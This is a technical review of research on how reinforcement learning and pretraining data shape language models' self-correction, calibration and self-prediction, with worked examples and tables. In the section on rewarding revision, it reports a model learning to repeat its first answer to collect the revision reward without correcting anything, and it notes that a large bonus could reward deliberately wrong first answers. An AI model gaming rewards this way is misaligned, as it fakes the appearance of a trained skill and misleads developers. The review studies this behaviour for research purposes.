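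Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

Suppose that after a mistake the model rechecks its work 5% of the time and otherwise carries on. If rechecking leads to the right answer in 40% of cases and carrying on in 2%, solutions with a recheck will score higher on average. The model will gradually recheck more often after a mistake, although nobody has told it where the mistake was or to look for one.

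The signal is crude. When a model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, the mistake gets the same positive score as the correction. Over many solutions this mostly averages out, because mistakes are more common in solutions that fail. However, *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) points out that a single success-or-failure reward does not identify which assumption was mistaken or when a correction should apply.

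A model can also get the reward by avoiding the mistake altogether. Training can't strengthen rechecking if none of the sampled solutions contains it, so the result depends heavily on what the starting model already does.

### The same training on Qwen and Llama

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models did badly at first. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

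Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviours in the models' reasoning:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or dividing the problem into smaller steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than the small Llama, and more often than Llama 3.1 70B, which is over twenty times as large. The 70B model generally showed them more often than the small Llama, but it still rarely backtracked. It almost certainly predicts ordinary text better than either small model, so this is some evidence that a lower loss doesn't make a model backtrack often. However, the evidence comes from only one puzzle, and a model may be able to backtrack but seldom do it.

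Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so we can't tell from comparing them which differences mattered. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed Llama's behavior before reinforcement learning by briefly fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a step they call priming. When the solutions included backtracking, Llama matched or outperformed Qwen after reinforcement learning. When they contained only empty reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length, Llama still reached only 30% to 35%, so longer output alone wasn't enough.

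Priming worked equally well when all the example solutions ended in wrong answers. Llama apparently needed a habit of trying something, checking it and trying again, which reinforcement learning could then make useful. In the model primed with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two. This fits Countdown, where it is easy to check a total and try another combination. The experiment didn't test whether a model can find a subtle flaw in an argument it has just written, which is harder than checking a total.

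Priming may not contradict Ye and colleagues' advice against teaching correction through fine-tuning, because Llama had already been trained on a vast amount of human text, and the reinforcement learning then trained it on its own attempts. A little fine-tuning may be enough to start a behaviour that further training can develop, even if it can't teach the whole skill to a model that has never been trained on corrections.

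Gandhi and colleagues also tested more general text. They found little verification or backtracking in a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages. They built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from documents rich in the four behaviours and the other from documents with almost none, and used a larger Qwen model to rewrite both in the same format. Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning after further pretraining on the rich set, but improved little after further pretraining on the other.

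Ordinary mathematical text can help too. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical text that they hadn't selected for reflection. The model then gained much more from reinforcement learning than it did without the extra pretraining. So general mathematical knowledge probably explains part of Qwen's advantage over Llama.

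Liu and colleagues also suspect that the developers of Qwen2.5 included questions with their answers in the pretraining text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five maths tests when given only the question, but 0.0% when the question was placed inside DeepSeek's instructions for writing out reasoning. Training that starts from those instructions can produce a large apparent gain just by restoring what the model could already do.

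### Rewarding the revision itself

Before reasoning models became common, researchers often trained self-correction as a separate second attempt. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. They then asked it to look for errors and rewrite its solution, without telling it whether its first answer was right.

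The table compares Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, with several alternatives. They report repairs and damage as shares of all problems, which the table converts into the repair and damage rates used earlier.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
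| Fine-tuning on wrong solutions paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Fine-tuning on successful revisions taught the model to change its answer even when the answer was right. Pairing wrong solutions with right ones worked better, but adding examples in which both answers were right made the model stop changing its answers. As fine-tuning on the paired solutions went on, the model corrected more errors in a fixed set of old solutions but fewer in the solutions it was now writing.

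Reinforcement learning avoids that mismatch because the model practises on its current mistakes. But when only the second answer was rewarded, the model learned to give its best first answer and then repeat it, which earned the same reward on the training problems as a real correction. Training on single attempts raised first-answer accuracy to 61.8%, but revision then lowered accuracy to 59.4%.

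SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, it rewards good second answers while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model, so that there are still mistakes to correct. In the second, it rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement:

bonus = α × (reward for second answer − reward for first answer)

If α is 2, changing a wrong answer to a right one earns a bonus of 2, and changing a right answer to a wrong one brings a penalty of 2. Repeating an answer earns no bonus. With a bonus this large, a model could in theory get more reward by giving a wrong first answer and then correcting it. That doesn't seem to have been a problem on MATH, where first answers became more accurate.

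SCoRe changed the effect of revision from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. For Gemini 1.0 Pro on the programming test HumanEval, however, the gain from revision rose by 9.2 points, and 7.3 of those came from correcting more wrong answers.

Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with fresh attempts. With 32 solutions per problem, taking the most common answer from independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points. When half of the solutions were revisions instead, the gain was 10.5 points. So after this training, seeing the earlier attempt helped, which few studies of self-correction have shown. But the method needs an answer key during training, and the experiment covered only one round of revision.

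### Was reflection in DeepSeek-R1 new?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero suggests that separate instructions to revise are less necessary than they seemed. DeepSeek trained it from DeepSeek-V3-Base using reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers and a required format. During training, it began to interrupt and re-examine its own solutions, once writing "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Its score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

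According to DeepSeek, reflection emerged from the right incentives, without anyone teaching the model how to reason. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

Those counts may overstate the growth in reflection, because the solutions also grew much longer during training. Longer solutions would contain more reflective words even if the model reflected no more often per page. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of a solution at step 8,200, and both accuracy and length jumped at that point. Some of the later increase in "wait" may therefore be due to the higher limit.

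Liu and colleagues questioned whether the behaviour was new. They ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH questions and found that it already reflected a fair amount, writing in one answer, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, but its answers weren't necessarily more accurate when it did. This may be partly because models reflect more on hard problems, as with the "moments of insight" in other reasoning models.

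Liu and colleagues also found a flaw in GRPO that could make solutions longer without making them better. The method divides a solution's score by its length, so a wrong solution with a score of −1 has a penalty of 0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.001 if it is 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When they removed the division in a smaller model, its wrong answers became much shorter and its accuracy held up. The flaw may therefore have caused some of the growth in reasoning length that had looked like a sign of reflection.

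DeepSeek's description of the pretraining data weakens the case that the reflection is new. The base model was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including many reasoning traces. DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately add synthetic text, but some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. It also concludes that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which is fairly close to Liu and colleagues' view.

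Reinforcement learning still made an important difference, turning a base model that occasionally writes "wait" into one that regularly stops, rechecks and solves far more competition problems. The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning didn't create reflection from nothing, but it doesn't show that the base model could already reflect as effectively as R1-Zero.

### What work in 2026 adds

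More recent evidence mostly suggests that self-correction originates before reinforcement learning. For example, Kou and colleagues found that the use of "wait" jumped during OLMo-3's mid-training. They also review research in which reinforcement learning mainly sharpens what the base model does. In one study they cite, even faulty rewards strengthened behaviours the base model already had. In another, more careful sampling from a base model matched the results of reinforcement learning.

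Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning may add new abilities. Kou and colleagues cite a report that self-verification emerged during reinforcement learning in a trillion-parameter model. But the report doesn't include how often the base model already used self-verification phrases, so we can't tell whether the behaviour was new. Other work suggests that very long reinforcement learning may extend the set of problems a model can solve.

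The amplification account has held up better as an explanation of where reflection comes from than as a full explanation of how it becomes useful. In Kou and colleagues' study, human experts found a large rise in real revisions after reinforcement learning, which is more than a change in vocabulary.

Reinforcement learning can also weaken self-correction. *R³L* (2026) has a model reflect on an attempt and try again, and measures how much the average reward improves. For most combinations of model and task, the improvement was close to zero at the start of training and grew as the models learned the tasks and trained on verified corrections. In two similar methods without training on verified corrections, this ability deteriorated.

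A successful training method may even make self-correction harder to see. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model attempts a task, gets feedback from its environment, writes a reflection and tries again. The model then learns to produce the improved answer directly from the original question. If this works, the model makes fewer mistakes and has less to correct, so a test that counts corrections could miss the benefit.

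### Comparisons that hold loss fixed

Kumar and colleagues' experiment is the clearest evidence that training with reward can produce large differences in self-correction between finished models with the same pretraining loss. Gemini 1.5 Flash has the same base model before and after SCoRe, so its pretraining loss does not change.

The evidence that pretraining data affects self-correction is less direct. Gandhi and colleagues come closest to a comparison at equal loss, because they trained two copies of the same Llama model on equal amounts of mathematical text in the same format. Each set of text had 8.3 million tokens, which is tiny by pretraining standards, so the two models' losses on ordinary text probably stayed close. But they didn't match the models on loss, and they measured puzzle scores and visible behaviours instead of repair and damage rates.

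Ye and colleagues matched their models on training tokens, not on loss. Loss could also be misleading here, because the model trained on text with errors, which solved more problems, could have the higher loss on correct solutions. A model that perfectly predicts text with an error probability of 0.5 assigns half its probability to wrong steps, so on an error-free solution it gives each correct step half the probability that a model trained on error-free text would. This adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the total loss at every step, or about 0.02 per token if a step is 30 tokens long.

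That penalty should mostly disappear if training ignores the loss on the inserted errors. Ye and colleagues tried this and got an average accuracy of 97.7%, compared with 97.5% when they included that loss. Two models could therefore be about equally good at these problems and still differ in loss.

To test the data explanation better, researchers could train models on two corpora that differ only in how many corrections they contain. They would choose checkpoints with equal loss on the same ordinary text, measure repair and damage rates, and then give both models the same reinforcement learning. None of these studies did that. The results from OLMo-3 and Llama suggest that the model trained on more corrections would start to check its work sooner, but they don't show whether it would still have an advantage after a long period of reinforcement learning.

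## Does lower loss make a model better at knowing what it knows?

Calibration has the clearest theoretical link to loss of any metacognitive skill. Cross-entropy is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies, so pretraining directly pushes a model towards calibration. But a lower loss doesn't guarantee better calibration. Base models seem to be fairly well calibrated over a wide range of sizes, and post-training often makes them overconfident. Introspection, meaning a model's access to facts about itself that an outsider can't infer, has no comparable theoretical link to loss, and there is less evidence about it.

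### Why cross-entropy favours accurate probabilities

Suppose that a certain kind of sentence continues with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and nothing in the text shows which will come. If a model gives "yes" the probability p, the earlier formula for yes-or-no predictions becomes:

expected loss = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.7, where the expected loss is 0.611. It is 0.693 at p = 0.5, 0.765 at 0.9 and 1.389 at 0.99. The same calculation shows that, for any true frequency, the expected loss is lowest when p equals that frequency. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Another example is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

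A model that assigns a probability of 90% in these cases can lower its loss by 0.154 by assigning 70% instead, without learning anything new about the sentences. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use a similar argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why base models tend to be calibrated. They imagine multiplying the probabilities of all outputs above some threshold by the same factor. If the model is miscalibrated at that threshold, some factor would lower the loss, so the model is not yet at a local minimum. A model flexible enough to make this simple adjustment should learn it in training.

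But the loss at a local minimum isn't necessarily low. Suppose a second model can divide the same sentences into two equal groups, one where "yes" follows 95% of the time and one where it follows 45% of the time. If it states those probabilities, it is perfectly calibrated, like the first model, but its expected loss is 0.443 instead of 0.611. The whole difference comes from its ability to tell the two groups apart. A calibrated model's loss can therefore keep falling as it gets better at distinguishing sentences, while its calibration stays the same.

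A model can also be well calibrated without knowing the answers. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model solely to reduce its calibration error brought that error near zero, but the model's accuracy was 25% because it had drifted towards random guessing.

Kalai and colleagues point out that a calibrated model with no information about someone's birthday should give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, so any date it names will almost certainly be wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They also show that the share of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many other facts the model has never seen. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The spread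 of probabilities over many dates indicates that the model has no reliable answer, but the user sees only the one date it produces.

### From tokens to whole answers

Training loss measures how well a model predicts each token, but users want to know whether to trust a whole answer. Suppose that, when asked for the capital of France, a model writes "Paris" 30% of the time, "It's Paris" 25% of the time and "The capital of France is Paris" 15% of the time, and names other cities the remaining 30% of the time. The model's confidence in Paris is the sum of the first three, 70%, even though no single wording has a probability above 30%.

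If only 60% of the answers a model gave with high confidence were right, it could lower its loss by reducing the probability of every wording of its top answer. This is harder than adjusting a single token, because an answer that starts with "It's" could still end in "Rome". To adjust the first token correctly, the model needs some information about which answer it is likely to give.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove that a model is calibrated on answers grouped by meaning if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn, and that an adjustment is easy to learn when the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. The conjecture has only partial theoretical support, so they tested it in more than 650 experiments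 on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered mathematical and factual questions directly. When they reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was often much lower than its accuracy. This fits the theory, because a model usually can't predict beforehand what answer its reasoning will reach.

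Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error in base models that answered directly. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones. The researchers didn't compare the models' losses, but loss must vary greatly across these sizes, so it probably has little effect on this kind of calibration.

A model that is calibrated on short answers may not be calibrated on long ones. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's average loss on human text with its entropy, which is the average loss it would have on text it generates itself. The two should be equal in a calibrated model. In base models, the entropy starts close to the loss and rises as the output gets longer, probably because the model sometimes produces an odd token and then has to continue from it.

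On stories and Wikipedia articles, larger models had almost as much calibration error as smaller ones. Cao and colleagues found that the error scaled roughly as model size to the power −0.05 on those texts, and −0.3 on code. Even with an exponent of −0.1, cutting the error to a tenth would take a ten-billion-fold increase in model size, compared with about 2,000-fold at −0.3. So a model can get steadily better at predicting prose written by people while the text it generates still drifts almost as much as before.

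### Calibration before and after post-training

Earlier results were more favourable to scale. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, and calibration improved with size in almost all cases. Calibration became much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

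This doesn't necessarily conflict with the later result, because the probability of a single letter is a different measure from the share of sampled answers with the same meaning. Some of the improvement may also come from handling the format better, since adding a few worked examples to the prompt improved calibration too.

Kadavath and colleagues also asked models whether their own proposed answers were true. When the 52-billion-parameter model gave an answer more than a 50% chance of being true, that answer was much more likely to be right than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. Separating right answers from wrong ones is a different skill from calibration, since a model can rank its answers perfectly and still state the wrong percentages. It may be the skill that lower loss improves. In the "yes" and "no" example, the second model had a lower loss because it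 could separate the two groups of sentences.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions. The two matched closely in the base model, but much less closely after post-training. Pretraining loss can't explain this change, because the post-trained model was built from the same base model.

The scoring-rule argument suggests a cause. Suppose a model can't tell which of two answers is right, but answer A is right 60% of the time. Cross-entropy is lowest if the model gives A a probability of 60%. With a reward of 1 for each right answer, choosing A 60% of the time earns 0.52 on average, and always choosing it earns 0.60. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes A's probability towards 100%, though A is still right only 60% of the time. Most benchmarks encourage guessing in a similar way. Nine of the ten popular ones that Kalai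 and colleagues looked at gave no credit for "I don't know".

Nakkiran and colleagues found the expected pattern in three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses, both trained with cross-entropy, were fairly well calibrated. A version then trained further with DPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, was much worse calibrated.

Some of the damage to calibration is easy to undo. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly calibrated, but that raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. This divides the log-probabilities by 2.5, so probabilities of 99% and 1% become about 86% and 14%. Because the options stay in the same order, the fix suggests that the model had kept much of its information about which answers were likely and was mainly overconfident.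 In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, adjusting the temperature reduced a DPO model's calibration error from 0.195 to 0.113, while fine-tuning designed to improve calibration reduced it to 0.024.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that reinforcement learning on answers a program can check also leaves reasoning models far too confident in their wrong answers. Their analysis shows that the updates that raise accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error. They separated the two objectives, which greatly reduced overconfidence while matching the accuracy of GRPO. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that another method improved both accuracy and calibration in mathematics and code, so the conflict seems avoidable.

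Developers can also put a proper scoring rule into the reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method in which the model states a confidence along with its answer and the reward depends on both. For example, the reward could be 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. A model whose answer has a 60% chance of being right would average 0.20 if it stated 100% confidence and 0.36 if it stated 60%.

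Such a reward works less well if the model almost always states the same high confidence, because training then has few other responses to reinforce. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by first fine-tuning the model to state a wider range of confidence levels, which improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. Priming Llama with examples of backtracking before reinforcement learning helped for much the same reason.

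It is hard to say how well calibrated the leading models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They warn that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when the confidence it states in words is not, or the reverse. They also cite evidence that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. This resembles the blind spot for errors in a model's own output and may partly explain it.

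### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model that can predict which questions it will get right may only have learned which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models pretrained on different text and trained each to predict whether it could answer trivia questions. On questions that only the first model could answer, the first model's average predicted chance of success was 46.3% and the second's was 40.9%. On questions that only the second could answer, the first model's average was 40.8% and the second's was 47.7%. So each model's predictions reflected what it knew itself, but only slightly.

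Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about their responses to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character of the response would be or whether a number in it would be even, without letting them write the response first. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then fine-tuned a different model on the same examples. If only the information in the examples mattered, the second model should have predicted the first as well as the first predicted itself. The table gives accuracy on kinds of task not in the training set.

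| Model to predict | Itself, before training | Itself, after training | Another model, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.3% | 37.3% | about 36.5% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The result for Llama is the most striking because GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour much less accurately than Llama did. More examples didn't close the gap. In a separate test, GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

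Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning data included no questions about how GPT-4o would behave. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the model wasn't just recalling facts from its earlier training.

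They suggest that the model internally works out the start of its response and then reads off the property it was asked about. That would explain why the trained models had trouble with longer outputs, such as naming the main character of a story they would write. The training also didn't consistently improve results on most other tests of self-knowledge, including one in which copies of a model had to coordinate. On this account, the ability is narrower than "introspection" suggests, because the model is partly doing the task silently.

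In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey tested whether models can report on their internal states by inserting the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activity and examining what the model reported. A report counted as introspection only if it was accurate, depended on the internal state, and couldn't have been inferred from the model's earlier output. The models produced such reports, but inconsistently.

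*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text fixed and disturbed the model's internal state at different positions. It identified internal components that influence whether the model reports a disturbance and which position it names. But a model may be able to notice a disturbance without knowing what it is. Lederman and Mahowald argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that this ability does not depend on the disturbance's content.

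### Scale, loss or post-training?

Binder and colleagues' results weakly support a link between lower loss and better self-prediction. GPT-3.5 was 0.8 points better than Llama at predicting GPT-3.5's behavior. GPT-4o, which has a lower loss than GPT-3.5, was 12.8 points better than Llama at predicting GPT-4o's behavior. But these are only two models, and they differ in much besides loss.

Post-training has a clearer effect. Before the special fine-tuning, the models predicted their own responses about as well as always guessing the most common one would. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 16.8 points without changing its pretraining loss. Large size may not be essential either, since *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites work on training small models to introspect.

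The best evidence from within a pretraining run comes from Olmo3.1-32B, which learned to locate disturbances in its internal activity only in the last few checkpoints. Loss usually falls much more gradually, but the ability could still depend on loss crossing a threshold, or it could come from a change in the training text near the end.

There is reason to expect loss to track calibration more closely than it tracks introspection. When a model misjudges the probability of the next token, its loss on that token rises. Spotting an error affects loss much less directly, because visible corrections are rare in training text. And hardly any of that text describes what a particular model would do, because people wrote nearly all of it before the model existed.

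Nakkiran and colleagues' theory points to a partial exception. If a model has to anticipate its own answers to be calibrated, lowering the loss favours a limited kind of self-prediction. They found some support for this by training small LoRA adapters to predict the answers of Qwen2.5 base models. The models that learned this most easily were also the best calibrated. But a model might use such information to choose its next token without being able to report it, which would fit the poor results Binder and colleagues found before fine-tuning.

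### Separating calibration from the rest of the loss

Researchers could test this contrast on a series of checkpoints by measuring how much of the loss comes from poor calibration. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and fits a correction that takes only the model's probabilities as input, not the text. Researchers would fit the correction on half of the held-out documents and measure how much it lowers the loss on the other half. That reduction is a lower bound on the calibration error.

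In the first example, a correction that lowered 90% to 70% would reduce the loss by 0.154, which is the full calibration error. A correction that only lowered it to 80% would reduce the loss by about 0.125. A small reduction therefore doesn't prove that a model is well calibrated, because a better correction might reduce the loss further.

Researchers would also need to test the same checkpoints on whole answers, with repeated sampling as in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments. Besides the usual calibration error, they should report the Brier score and how often a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, because a model can bring its calibration error close to zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence.

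For introspection, they could give every checkpoint the same self-prediction training and train one outside model on the same facts about each checkpoint:

self-prediction advantage = accuracy in predicting itself − outside model's accuracy

If theory and the existing results are right, calibration error on short answers should become small early in pretraining and then stay roughly level as loss falls, while the model's confidence keeps getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If the self-prediction advantage also rose steadily, and was similar for models of different sizes at equal loss, that would be the first good evidence that introspection tracks loss. Applying different post-training to copies of one checkpoint would show how much each skill can change while pretraining loss stays fixed.

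## Measures proposed in place of loss

A developer who doubts average loss can measure loss on better-chosen tokens instead, or score text the model generates. Measuring loss on chosen tokens takes little compute and works on any base model. Scoring generated text comes closer to measuring self-correction, but it takes much more compute, and the results depend heavily on how the test is run.

### Loss on the right answer

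One simple change is to show the model a question and count only the tokens of the correct answer:

answer loss = −(1 ÷ bytes in the answer) × Σ log₂ p(token, given the question and the answer so far)

Answer loss helps most with small models. Two models that fail every GSM8K problem both score zero, but their answer losses differ if one gives the right solutions a thousand times the probability that the other does.

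Qin and colleagues used answer loss, but it followed ordinary held-out loss so closely that it added little. It should be more useful where ordinary loss tracks ability poorly, as with the Nexus optimizer, which raised benchmark scores while barely lowering the loss.

A lower loss on the right answer doesn't guarantee more right answers, because the measure ignores how probable each wrong answer is. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.20 and each wrong answer at most 0.15. Its most probable answer is right, and its loss is 1.61 (in natural logarithms). Another model gives the right answer 0.30 and one wrong answer 0.50. Its loss is lower, at 1.20, but its most probable answer is wrong.

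Answer loss also depends on the wording of the reference solution. A model that would solve the problem another way gives the reference a low probability and scores poorly. Because the prompt contains no mistake, answer loss can't show whether the model would correct one.

### LongPPL

Fang and colleagues designed LongPPL in 2024 for a different problem, which is whether a model uses the distant parts of a long document. Most tokens are easy to predict from the last few sentences, so average perplexity hardly reflects this ability. To find the tokens that do, an evaluator model predicts each one twice:

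long–short difference = ln p(token, given all earlier text) − ln p(token, given recent text only)

LongPPL computes perplexity only on tokens that an evaluator model predicts reasonably well, and much better with a long context than with a short one. Suppose a novel names a character's sister in chapter one and mentions her again in chapter twenty. The evaluator might give her name a probability of 0.60 given all the preceding text and 0.02 given only the last few pages, a difference of 3.4 in natural log probability. For a word such as "the", the difference would be close to zero, so LongPPL would leave it out. Fang and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.96 between LongPPL and scores on long-document benchmarks, far stronger than for ordinary perplexity.

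The evaluator and the cut-offs determine which tokens count, so a weak evaluator would leave out the hardest ones. LongPPL also doesn't directly measure self-correction, since a token can depend on distant text even when there is no mistake to correct. But the same method could identify the places in a text where a mistake is corrected.

### A loss for moments of correction

To build such a measure, one could start with pairs of passages that differ only in a single error, such as 17 × 6 = 112 in one and 17 × 6 = 102 in the other. Both passages would continue with the same objection. An evaluator model would then keep the tokens that the error makes much more likely:

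correction difference = ln p(token, given the text with the error) − ln p(token, given the text without it)

If the evaluator gives "wait" a probability of 0.30 after 112 and 0.01 after 102, the log probabilities differ by 3.4 and the token stays in. The measure would be each checkpoint's average loss on the remaining tokens in the passages with errors.

Measuring loss only on the correction tokens would remove most of the averaging problem. In the earlier example, the probability of the right continuation rose from 0.01 to 0.5, but the average loss barely moved. The loss on the correction tokens alone would fall from 4.61 to 0.69.

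A model that wrote "wait" after everything would also score well, so researchers would have to report how likely the same words are in the error-free passages. They would also have to report the probability of the corrected answer, here 102, separately, because a model can object to an answer without being able to fix it. A model that would object with "Actually" or "Hmm" would score poorly because it gives "wait" a low probability, and listing every possible objection is impractical.

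Essential AI's perplexity test on OLMo-2 resembles part of this design. It compares right and wrong final answers that follow the same faulty reasoning, so it covers the fix but not the objection. It also had no error-free passages for comparison. It is unclear whether anyone has built the full version.

Even a well-made correction loss would use errors and corrections that the model didn't write. To cover the model's own errors, researchers would have to collect its failed solutions and write a correction for each, and those corrections might not match the model's own style.

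### What repeated sampling shows

Sampling measures let the model write its own answers. pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has the same chance p of solving a given problem on every attempt, then for that problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Two models with the same accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) can differ widely in pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If one model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, and another always solves the same 2% of problems and never solves the rest, both have a pass@1 of 2%. With 32 attempts, the first model reaches 48% and the second stays at 2%.

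This difference matters for reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen solutions that appear in the samples. With 16 samples per problem, the first model would produce at least one correct solution for about 28% of the problems in each round. The second would produce no correct solutions to learn from on the problems it can't already solve.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested whether pass@k predicts the result of reinforcement learning. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints saved along the way. Even a checkpoint that had seen only 4 billion tokens improved from about 2% to about 18% on GSM8K. On both GSM8K and MATH, checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher one afterwards.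 A developer can therefore use pass@k to roughly forecast the result without running reinforcement learning.

The forecast covers the final score, which is easier to predict than the improvement from reinforcement learning. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same text started and finished higher on MATH than the smaller model, but it didn't gain more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining produced a much larger gain. The 4-billion model presumably had the lower loss on ordinary text, so the content of the training text again seems to matter more than how well a model predicts text in general.

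For some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning failed with some random seeds and worked with others. The main results include only the runs that worked, so a forecast for a single run at that stage would be less reliable than the published trend suggests.

A base model's pass@k is not a fixed ceiling either. When Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to base checkpoints, pass@32 rose along with pass@1. When they first fine-tuned the model on example solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. The rise in pass@32 complicates the view that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, though 32 samples are too few to show that the base model could not produce a solution.

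### Sampling lift

Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileLLM-R2*, used a related measure while training a 2.5-billion-parameter model for phones and other small devices. They call it sampling lift:

sampling lift = pass@16 − pass@1

The lift from pass@1 to pass@16 has been interpreted as the ability that post-training can still draw on, because it counts problems the model can solve but usually doesn't. Late in pretraining, pass@1 kept rising while pass@16 levelled off or fell, so the lift shrank. Post-training also improved these later checkpoints less than earlier ones.

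The lift is hard to interpret by itself, as a simple calculation shows for a model with an equal chance of solving every problem.

| Chance of solving a problem in one try | pass@16 | Sampling lift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 56.0% | 51.0 |
| 50% | 100.0% | 50.0 |
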